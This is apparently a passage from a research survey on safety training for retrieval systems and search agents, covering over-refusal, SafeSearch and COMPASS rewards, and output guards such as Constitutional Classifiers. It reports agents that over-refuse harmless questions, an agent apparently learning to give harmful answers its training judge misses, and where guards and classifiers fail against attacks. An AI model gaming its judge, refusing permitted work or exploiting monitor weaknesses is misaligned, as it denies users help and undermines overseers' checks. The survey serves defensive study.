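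The harmless conversations probably account for much of this result, although Ackerman and Panickssery did not test the recipe without them. In long, friendly chats, two judge models rated the untuned model's answers better 52–59% of the time and the tuned model's better 18–23% of the time, apparently because the tuned model explained less. The inputs were no longer than about 8,000 tokens, and the over-refusal test used short prompts. Maskey and colleagues' RAGRefuse would be a better test of over-refusal in retrieval systems. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B already refused more than half of RAGRefuse's harmless questions, so even a small increase would matter.

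### Training on retrieval-style prompts

KeywordRAG, one of eight tasks, comes closest to safety training for retrieval among the published datasets from 2024 to 2026 that have been tested in this way. Most fine-tuning on retrieved passages has other aims. *Stable-RAG* (2026) trains models so that passage order causes fewer wrong answers. *Enhancing RAG with Active Learning on Conversation Records* (2025) trains them to decline questions they cannot answer. Neither method addresses harmful requests.

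The method in both could serve safety, however. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l, and minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here π_ref is the model before training, β controls how strongly the training favours the preferred answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. For safety, x would be a harmful question with five harmless passages, y_l the model's unsafe answer, and y_w the refusal it gave without the passages. An experiment like that of An and colleagues produces such pairs as a by-product. The training data would also need harmless questions on the same subjects, with the helpful answer preferred.

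Adding harmless retrieval-style prompts to the training data may not be enough. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from a guard model, then added 1,970 prompts from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages. With these prompts, helpfulness improved more but harmfulness fell less. The paper suggests this is because longer prompts make the training signal for harm less stable. However, the untuned model's helpfulness score was 2.72 in one evaluation and 2.94 in the other, so the two probably used different prompts, which makes the results hard to compare. Harmfulness also has little room to fall on harmless Wikipedia questions.

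Researchers sometimes tune retrieval agents on short examples too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful and 80 benign requests, none of which included a tool call or a tool's output. A direct comparison between tuning on such requests alone and tuning on the same requests with retrieved pages attached is still needed.

### What developers disclose

Model reports usually describe long-context training and safety training separately. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for businesses, is typical. For long inputs, it describes synthetic questions about fragments of long documents and training at lengths of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. Its account of safety covers harm categories and two "safety modes" that a customer can choose between, but does not mention long documents.

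xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on benign and harmful requests. The refusal test that it describes consists of single-turn requests.

The most detailed recent account is Reflection's report on Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026 with a context window of a million tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the supervised data for the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour:

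| Data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
| Long-context question answering | 3.78% | 8.56% |

Based on these shares, the average safety example was about a twentieth as long as the average long-context one. The long-context tasks had inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, and Reflection graded the answers on correctness, completeness and whether the document supported them. Further training rewarded faithfulness to the source and focused on inputs over 32,000 tokens. Harm was not a listed criterion in either case. Such training makes a model better at answering from documents, but without matching safety data it could also strengthen the habit that weakens refusals in retrieval systems.

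Beam's later safety training used mostly single-turn requests, along with longer conversations, attacks and tool use, but it had no category for long documents. In some supervised conversations, the model learns to recover from earlier violations, much as in the many-shot examples. Reflection reports that reinforcement learning at this stage raised the rate at which the teacher model handled harmful requests properly by 8.3% in relative terms, but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed part of the gain and most of the drop.

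Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report, which describes a mitigation for many-shot attacks, is still more specific about safety on long inputs than any of these three. Even so, Ackerman and Panickssery's long attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B until the researchers retrained it. Developers may well do more than they publish, since safety data is sensitive and details could help attackers. A company choosing a model for long documents can't rely on the model report to judge its safety on them. It has to run its own test, with harmful and harmless questions placed in documents like the ones its users will upload.

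## Training search agents to search and answer safely

A search agent makes choices before it answers, such as whether to search and what to search for. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalize those choices directly, whereas fine-tuning gives the model finished answers to imitate. In the main published test, reinforcement learning cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's rate of harmful answers by more than 90% without making it worse at ordinary questions. The cut was smaller, between about 47% and 85%, when other judges graded the answers or another team repeated the training.

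### The loop and the reward

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, write what a search agent reads at step *t* as

C_t = (I, x, r_<t, q_<t, D_<t)

where I is the agent's instructions, x the user's request, and r, q and D the reasoning, queries and retrieved passages from earlier steps. The model then writes either more reasoning and a new query, or its final answer. If it writes a query, the retriever adds passages to the context and the loop repeats. The complete record, from the first thought to the answer, is a trajectory. In their experiments, the agent could search up to three times and received three Wikipedia passages each time. (A red-teaming benchmark also called *SafeSearch* is unrelated. It uses 300 test cases to examine how unreliable search results mislead agents.)

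In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a question, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The aim is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for trajectory y, π the model in training, and π_ref again the model before training. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Two algorithms are common. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second model, while GRPO compares it with the average for several attempts at the same question.

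Search-R1, a widely copied method from 2025, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Every training question is harmless and has an answer, so a refusal always gets a reward of 0.

### What happens when only correct answers count

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested what this kind of training does to refusals. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, with these rewards:

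| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, required format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, wrong format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, required format, passages contain the right answer | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, required format, passages lack the right answer | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 0.1 |
| No answer, wrong format | 0.0 |

The required format includes a search, so an agent that answers correctly from memory loses 0.2.

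They then gave the agents 871 harmful requests. A judge model rated the safety of the refusals, the answers and each search query, and they converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. Training mostly preserved the refusals. With local search, the refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. The trained Qwen often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the act. Llama refused nearly every request, but 57.1% of its web searches were harmful.

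The weakness appeared when the user or the application made the agent search before it could refuse. Qwen's query safety fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, and Llama's from 37.5 to 11.4. The agents tended to repeat the harmful request as a query and follow it with more specific queries.

These headline falls of 69% and 70% compare each trained agent with itself, with and without the forced search, although the abstract presents them as losses relative to the original models. The original Qwen also scored 36–37 when it had to search first, compared with an average of 32–33 for the agent trained with PPO. For Llama, the scores were about 23–28 before training and 16–19 after. The comparison is rough because the sets of requests differ, and GRPO did more damage than PPO. Still, searching first seems to cause most of the loss, with training adding a smaller amount.

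Zhan and colleagues measured harmful rates without forcing a search. They used two sets of plainly harmful requests, RRB (919 requests) and StrongREJECT (313):

| Model | Test set | Model alone | Untrained agent | Agent trained for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | RRB | 29.8% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RRB | 16.2% | 29.1% | 32.4% |
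| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RRB | 10.5% | 11.8% | not trained |
| Qwen2.5-14B | StrongREJECT | 8.8% | 7.9% | not trained |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | RRB | 5.9% | 12.7% | not trained |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | StrongREJECT | 1.9% | 11.2% | not trained |

They summarize this as agents being up to twice as harmful as their base models, and up to three times as harmful after training for usefulness alone. In the table, however, the largest ratio after training is 2.5, while Mistral's rate on StrongREJECT rose almost sixfold without any training, from a very low starting point. The 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed. On a third set, 500 WildTeaming prompts that use role-play and other tricks, the models gave harmful answers 56–87% of the time on their own, so searching could add little.

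The effect of training also depends on the algorithm. The figures above are for PPO. With GRPO, training Qwen2.5-7B only for correct answers lowered its harmful rates below the untrained agent's, to 23.0% on RRB and 20.0% on StrongREJECT. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the two algorithms. Zhan and colleagues set β five times higher for GRPO than for PPO, which may have kept the model closer to its original behaviour.

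Results outside search are mixed too. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning on agent tasks made models carry out more harmful tasks and refuse fewer. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without reducing safety, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always weaken refusals.

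### Why not just block the unsafe searches?

On RRB and StrongREJECT, agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they didn't search and the most when at least one query was unsafe. That pattern alone doesn't show that the queries cause the harm, because an agent already inclined to help with a harmful request will also search for it.

Zhan and colleagues tested this by skipping every search that a judge labelled unsafe. For the 7-billion-parameter agent trained to answer correctly, the harmful rate fell only from 32.4% to 30.5% on RRB and from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT. Removing unsafe documents from the results helped even less. The agent could still write a harmful answer from safe passages or from memory, which is a reason to change the agent itself.

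### How SafeSearch trains the agent

SafeSearch keeps the reward for correct answers and adds harmful requests with a reward of their own:

1. Shuffle 79,168 ordinary questions together with 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming's training set, which make up about 13% of the mix. Zhan and colleagues train on both at once because adding safety training afterwards often makes a model less useful.
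2. Let the agent search and answer.
3. Score ordinary questions by exact match. For harmful requests, have a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, score the answer and each query.
4. Update the model using only the tokens it wrote itself.

The training algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if it came from a retrieved document. Without this mask, a high reward would also make the model more likely to produce the words of the documents the search engine returned, because the retrieved text is part of the trajectory.

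For an ordinary question, the reward is

r = EM − 0.1 × (1 − fmt)

where EM is 1 for an exact match and fmt is 1 if the output has the right format. For a harmful request with *n* searches, it is

r = λ_s [ r_final + λ_q Σ_{t=1..n} η^(t−1) v(q_t) ]

The final reward, r_final, is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and a helpfulness grade from 1 to 4 for a safe one. A bare refusal gets 1, an answer that only educates the user about safety gets 2, one that offers partial help or a useful alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. A badly formatted answer loses any positive grade and a further 0.1. The query score v is +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one, and η = 0.9 makes later queries count slightly less. With PPO, the weights are λ_s = 0.5 and λ_q = 0.01.

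Grading safe answers for helpfulness follows OpenAI's safe-completion training, which judges the response rather than the user's presumed intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. SafeSearch is cruder because it penalizes a slightly unsafe answer as much as a dangerous one. OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5 and found it much more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also safer, particularly on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

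### The reward for one trajectory

Suppose a user asks how to track someone's location without their consent. The agent first searches for the laws on tracking people, which the judge labels safe. It then searches for ways to hide a tracker, which the judge labels unsafe. Its answer explains the law and suggests location sharing that both people agree to, and the judge gives it a 3. The queries contribute

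1 + 0.9 × (−3.5) = −2.15

and the total reward is

0.5 × [3 + 0.01 × (−2.15)] ≈ 1.489

Other choices would have earned:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Two safe queries, same answer | 1.510 |
| One safe and one unsafe query, same answer | 1.489 |
| No search, bare refusal | 0.500 |
| One safe and one unsafe query, unsafe answer | −0.761 |

Offering the alternative scores about a point more than refusing, and an unsafe answer scores 2.25 points less than the safe one. The unsafe query lowers the score by only 0.02. An unsafe query loses 3.5 times what a safe one gains, so searching raises the expected query term only if the judge is at least 78% likely to label the query safe (3.5 / 4.5).

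### Results for the 7-billion-parameter agent

Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the full reward and with parts of it removed. The harmful rate and helpfulness columns list results on RRB, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, in that order. The accuracy column lists results on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle, three sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Agent | Harmful rate (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Accuracy (%) |
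|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.1 / 27.3 / 83.9 | 2.52 / 2.19 / 2.79 | 45.5 / 28.1 / 30.7 |
| Correct answers only | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 2.55 / 2.24 / 2.88 | 54.9 / 38.3 / 38.7 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 2.69 / 2.65 / 2.16 | 54.9 / 39.8 / 40.8 |
| SafeSearch without query reward | 8.9 / 5.8 / 3.6 | 2.42 / 2.36 / 2.25 | 54.7 / 37.7 / 37.3 |
| SafeSearch without helpfulness grades | 2.6 / 1.6 / 1.9 | 1.81 / 1.70 / 1.45 | 54.5 / 38.5 / 37.6 |
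| SafeSearch without either | 3.0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 1.84 / 1.61 / 1.38 | 54.6 / 37.0 / 32.3 |

SafeSearch cut the harmful rate by 93% on RRB, 99% on StrongREJECT and 98% on WildTeaming compared with the agent trained only for correct answers. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Qwen2.5-3B had smaller reductions of 72%, 76% and 45%, and it still gave harmful answers to almost half of the WildTeaming prompts.

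The helpfulness scores are hard to compare because they average only over safe answers. The agent trained for correct answers scored 2.88, but it responded safely to only about 13% of the WildTeaming prompts. SafeSearch scored 2.16 and responded safely to 98%. If unsafe answers count as zero, the averages are about 0.4 for the first agent and 2.1 for SafeSearch.

The last row of the table, probably the most informative, shows an agent that received only a penalty for unsafe answers and a flat reward for safe ones. It was about as safe as the full SafeSearch agent, but mostly because it refused, and its helpfulness scores were below 2. So the safety data and the penalty account for nearly all the reduction in harm, and the more elaborate parts of the reward make the safe answers useful.

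### What the query reward adds

Removing only the query reward raised the harmful rate on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9% and made the safe answers less helpful on two of the three sets. This is a large effect for a term that changes the total reward by about 1%. Timing may explain part of it, because the agent receives the query reward as soon as it finishes a query, while the final reward comes after all the searches and reasoning and is harder to trace back to one choice.

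The query reward also reduced how often the agent searched. The agent trained for correct answers searched on 73% of RRB requests, the one without the query reward on 42%, and the full SafeSearch agent on 22%. On StrongREJECT, the full agent searched only 5% of the time, so it had learned to write safe answers mostly without searching. Searching less may leave it with fewer current sources for the safe alternatives it offers.

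Without helpfulness grades, the query reward instead raised the search rate on StrongREJECT from 1.4% to 19.9% and the harmful rate from 0.2% to 1.6%. When refusing already earns the full reward, training does little to encourage searches unless it also rewards them directly.

A single pair of training runs could differ by chance, but Zhan and colleagues also varied λ_q. Every setting above zero gave lower harm and higher helpfulness on average than zero did, so the query reward probably helps. The size of the benefit may depend on the model and the other rewards.

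### Other judges and another team

GPT-OSS-20B judged the SafeSearch agent's answers both during training and in the main results. An agent trained this way can learn to write answers that its judge passes, whether or not they are safe. Zhan and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 192 answers. GPT-OSS-20B matched the human safety labels on 89.1% of the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 on 94.3% and Llama Guard 4 on 78.1%.

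They then had Claude regrade the 7-billion-parameter agents. In 2026, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, repeated the SafeSearch training as a baseline for a method of their own and graded the results with three further judges. On RRB, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, the harmful rates for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Judge | Correct answers only (%) | SafeSearch (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
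| GPT-OSS-20B (Zhan and colleagues) | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 | 2.2 / 0.2 / 1.9 | 93% / 99% / 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Zhan and colleagues) | 34.5 / 40.6 / 91.5 | 7.2 / 5.9 / 15.7 | 79% / 85% / 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Shen and colleagues) | 44.4 / 41.9 / 87.0 | 18.7 / 17.9 / 23.4 | 58% / 57% / 73% |
| Qwen3-Max (Shen and colleagues) | 50.7 / 63.3 / 86.2 | 20.8 / 23.0 / 43.8 | 59% / 64% / 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Shen and colleagues) | 53.4 / 62.0 / 86.8 | 24.5 / 24.3 / 46.4 | 54% / 61% / 47% |

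Measured harm was somewhat higher for every agent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge than with GPT-OSS-20B. The gap was widest for SafeSearch on WildTeaming, at 14 points, compared with 4 for the agent trained for correct answers. The harmful training requests also came from WildTeaming, so SafeSearch was trained most on satisfying GPT-OSS-20B with requests of this kind. This suggests that it partly learned to give harmful answers that GPT-OSS-20B misses. SafeSearch's gain in helpfulness also disappeared with Claude as the judge. Its safe answers scored 2.27 on RRB, compared with 2.38 for the other agent's.

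Helpfulness is hard for a model to grade. GPT-OSS-20B's grades correlated only moderately with human ones (Kendall's τ of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which also trains models with a judge, tested two questions for grading helpfulness. With the better question, the judge scored the preferred answer higher in 77% of 300 pairs.

The weaker results from Shen and colleagues have several possible explanations. They were promoting a competing method and may have spent less effort on tuning SafeSearch, though they used its data and original settings. They also used different judges, and under GPT-4o-mini even the untrained agent had a higher harmful rate on RRB (37.3%) than in the original tests (29.1%). The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain in these ways. SafeSearch raised the untrained agent's harmful rate from 16.4% to 18.6% on RRB and from 10.2%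 to 19.8% on StrongREJECT, and lowered it only on WildTeaming, from 55.2% to 35.9%. It was still safer there than Llama trained only for correct answers. But if a model starts out fairly safe, learning to search may reduce its safety by more than this reward restores.

### Correcting individual steps

Shen and colleagues' method, COMPASS, trains on every kind of step, including how the agent extracts evidence from passages. It explores many trajectories for a harmful request and has a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score how risky each step is. The original model then writes safer replacements for the first risky step and later ones. The agent trains on these pairs of risky and safer steps with direct preference optimization, with the safer step as the preferred answer and everything before it as the prompt.

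This used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions. Under GPT-4o-mini, the harmful rates were:

| Model | Method | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSearch | 18.7% | 17.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | COMPASS | 14.1% | 16.6% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeSearch | 18.6% | 19.8% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | COMPASS | 7.6% | 5.8% | 30.3% |

The two methods perform similarly on Qwen. COMPASS has a clearer advantage on Llama and in compute, using 22 GPU-hours compared with 175. Its average accuracy on ordinary questions was also a little higher for both models. When Shen and colleagues only fine-tuned on the safer steps, the agents became safe but less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same with supervised safety tuning of a Qwen3-4B agent.

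Yang and colleagues avoid the judge altogether. Before training, they compare the model's hidden states at the start of harmful and harmless queries and compute a direction, d, that separates them. During training on ordinary questions, the reward becomes

r = r_task − λ max(0, h · d)

where h is the hidden state at the start of the query, both vectors have length one, and λ is 16. A query therefore costs more the further it points in the harmful direction. About 10% of Qwen's harmless queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, which was enough to train on without any harmful requests. The penalty added 0.3% to the computation.

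When the agents had to search first, Qwen scored 39.7 out of 100 on query safety with this training, compared with 37.0 for the original model. Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. The method prevents the damage from search training, but the scores are still very low. SafeSearch trains on harmful requests, so it could in principle do better than the original model. Testing its agents with a forced first search would show whether it does.

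Other recent methods for tool-using agents also reward several things at once. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), RUBAS scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its response and its helpfulness. FATE turns the agent's own failures into training examples and selects among them partly to keep over-refusal low.

### Harmless questions that sound harmful

Zhan and colleagues tested over-refusal on 300 questions from OR-Bench, with Claude Sonnet 4 labelling the refusals:

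| Agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | Over-refusal | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.4% | 3.49 |
| Correct answers only | 1.0% | 3.62 |
| SafeSearch | 12.1% | 3.49 |
| SafeSearch without helpfulness grades | 27.3% | 2.96 |

The helpfulness grades more than halved the refusals, which is good evidence for rewarding safe help. But the agent still refused about twelve times as often as the one trained only for correct answers. Zhan and colleagues point out that older models refuse far more of OR-Bench, over 90% for the Claude 3 series. For a developer deciding whether to add safety training to an agent, the increase from 1% or 5% to 12% matters more than the comparison with older models.

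Some of these refusals are mild. When one user asked for harmless compounds that imitate a dangerous reaction for a video, the agent declined to help imitate dangerous reactions but offered to suggest safe alternatives. The judge counted this as a refusal. The answer was still overly cautious, because the user had asked for something harmless.

The mix of training data probably contributes to the problem. The ordinary questions are trivia, and the harmful requests are openly harmful or disguised. Neither SafeSearch nor COMPASS includes a set of harmless questions about poisons, weapons or hacking, which would teach the agent to distinguish them from harmful requests. Shen and colleagues also measured usefulness only on general-knowledge questions, which would not reveal this kind of over-refusal.

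### Larger models and the open web

SafeSearch and COMPASS tested their methods only on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The open web contains more operational detail about crimes and weapons, so an unsafe query there can return more harmful material.

Larger models may need this training less. Qwen2.5-14B was nearly as safe when run as an agent as it was alone. But size does not guarantee that a model stays safe as an agent, because the software around it matters too. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put GPT-5.2 into several research agents and sent it openly harmful requests. The model complied with 2% of them alone, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. The rate did not rise inside STELLA.

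Developers who cannot retrain such a model can still change its instructions and tools, though this causes similar over-refusal. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), adding a safety-reasoning step and an explicit refusal tool made GPT-4o and GPT-5 refuse over 90% of harmful agent tasks, up from none. The models also began to refuse 19% and 24% of harmless tasks, respectively.

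## Checking the model's output

Output moderation works with any model, including one available only through an API, and it can catch a dangerous answer wherever the details came from. A guard that reads only the response also needs little compute when the prompt is long. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service for *Constitutional Classifiers* and found that prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. Such a guard would process about 3% of the text in that sample.

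### When the guard's input stays short

The guard model's input contains no retrieved passages if the application sends it only the response, or only the response and the user's question. She et al. found that adding the passages flips some of the guard's verdicts on responses.

The response can also be long. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which covered prompts and responses together, the strict setting of Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught 85% of unsafe texts in 256-word inputs but 18% in 32,768-word inputs. Few responses are that long, but a system that quotes its sources at length adds long passages from the documents to the text being checked.

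Reasoning models may also write thousands of tokens of notes before they answer. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested guards on reasoning traces and answers that people had labelled. Their 8-billion-parameter guard, trained partly on such traces, had an F1 score of 84.0, while Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3. If the product hides the reasoning from users, the guard can judge the answer alone.

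### Waiting for the full response

The simplest design runs the guard once, on the complete response, before showing any of it. The guard can check the response as a whole, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. At 50 tokens per second, a 607-token response takes about 12 seconds to generate.

Checking one sentence at a time shortens the wait. *SentGuard*, a guard built for this, comes with formulas for the total delay. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the response, *M* the number of sentences, *v* the model's speed in tokens per second, and *D* the time for one check. Writing the response takes T = N / v. According to *SentGuard* (2026), the total times are

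T_finished = T + D

T_pause = T + M × D

T_overlap = T + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N / M) / v)

In the second design, the model pauses after every sentence until the guard has checked it. In the third, the model writes the next sentence during the check, so Δ is zero unless the guard is slower than the model. The average response in the test had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, this gives:

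| Design | First text appears | Response complete |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished response | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause after each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Keep writing during each check | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Running the guard while the model is still generating removes nearly all of the delay, and the guard becomes a bottleneck only when the model generates more than about 278 tokens per second. These are estimates from replayed responses, and a busy server could be slower. The guard also has to check each sentence without access to the text that follows.

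### Checking every token

Qwen3Guard comes in a version for finished responses and a streaming version, which classifies the text after every token. The streaming version adds small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model and reuses its earlier computations, so it processes each token only once. Zhao and colleagues compared it with rerunning the finished-response version after every 32 new tokens. For a 607-token response, rerunning would take 19 passes over about 6,100 tokens in total, ten times the length of the response.

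Training such a guard requires a label for each token, whereas most safety datasets only label whole responses. Zhao and colleagues generated the labels in three steps:

1. Cut an unsafe response off after each token in turn, and have several language models continue it.
2. Mark the cut-off point if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and a large Qwen model agrees that the text so far is already unsafe.
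3. Give the first marked token and everything after it the label of the whole response.

The second model's agreement matters because some models produce harmful continuations of almost any opening. *Kelp* (2025) presents a streaming guard that needs only labels for whole responses, and reports better F1 scores than Qwen3Guard's streaming version in most of its comparisons.

Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate when streaming. On English responses, the average F1 score falls from 83.9 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter guard and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4-billion one. Both versions would probably do worse in a live system, because these averages use whichever of the guard's strict and loose settings scored better on each dataset, while a developer has to choose one.

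False alarms add up over tokens, as they do over the pieces of a long input. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token and independent errors, a guard would wrongly stop about 6% of 607-token responses. Qwen3Guard therefore waits for two unsafe tokens in a row. This prevents false alarms from isolated errors but does little when the guard flags several tokens in a row in a harmless phrase.

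In 813 responses where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the streaming guard's first flag fell inside that sentence nearly 86% of the time. Responses that included reasoning traces were harder, and the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such responses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its output checks than most developers. It trains its classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The 2025 system has an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier that reads only the response. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold.

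Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that guard against chemical-weapons requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet by itself blocked 14% of attacks unlike those in the training data, and adding the classifiers raised this to more than 95%. The system with classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and needed 23.7% more computation.

Almost all of that overhead comes from processing the prompt. Both classifiers are the same size, so the compute each uses is roughly proportional to the text it processes. The output classifier would account for about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues assumed an efficient implementation that checks each response once, and a less efficient one would use more compute.

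The output classifier's share of the protection is harder to determine. In a separate test on prompts from people trying to break an earlier version, 14% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both. The output classifier thus stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, but Sharma and colleagues did not report how it performed alone on these prompts. The output classifier would have more attacks to catch in a RAG system whose input guard misses more of them.

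Refusals varied widely with the system's settings and scope. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic. With the improved method, a constitution that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones led to false positives on about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, so a chemistry library is likely to have a higher refusal rate than a general chat service.

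### Reading the whole exchange

The 2026 successor gives up the short input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation before it. They did so because some harmful responses look harmless unless the reader also has the prompt. They then made the system cheaper in two stages, and compared all four versions:

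| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100%) | Serious failures per million test queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%, which is a large enough drop to be convincing.

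The differences in failure rates are less certain, because the testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. If the final system had the same failure rate as the first, the testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one failure. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty for the first generation found one attack that worked across many questions. Testers found no such attack against the final system in about 1,700 hours.

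Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in their own measurements, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore came before the new architecture, perhaps from different thresholds or training data.

These results concern people who try to disguise what they want. An ordinary harmful answer in a RAG system is usually in plain language, and a guard rarely needs five retrieved passages to classify it. The guard often needs the question, since an answer like "about 40 tablets" means little without it. Sending the guard the question and response without the documents keeps most of the useful context and leaves out the text that makes guards unstable. Cunningham and colleagues did not test that combination on retrieval systems.

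### Reusing the model's internal states

The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the language model has already computed. For each token *t*, it takes the model's hidden states from all layers, joined into one long vector ψ_t, and computes

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

where W and b are learned, and σ turns the score into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard of 4 billion parameters. The probe is therefore about 21,000 times cheaper.

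Training it raises a problem that all streaming checks share. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns dangerous. A classifier that has to predict the final label from the first paragraph will settle on 50% for both. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss:

L = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

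Here *y* is the label of the whole exchange, z_t is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless response is penalized heavily. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes the opposite trade-off by training a guard to forecast harm from a partial response. This can stop a response before the harmful part, but may also stop one that would have stayed harmless.

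When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent. Without the classifier, the probe would have to be much less sensitive to keep refusals that low.

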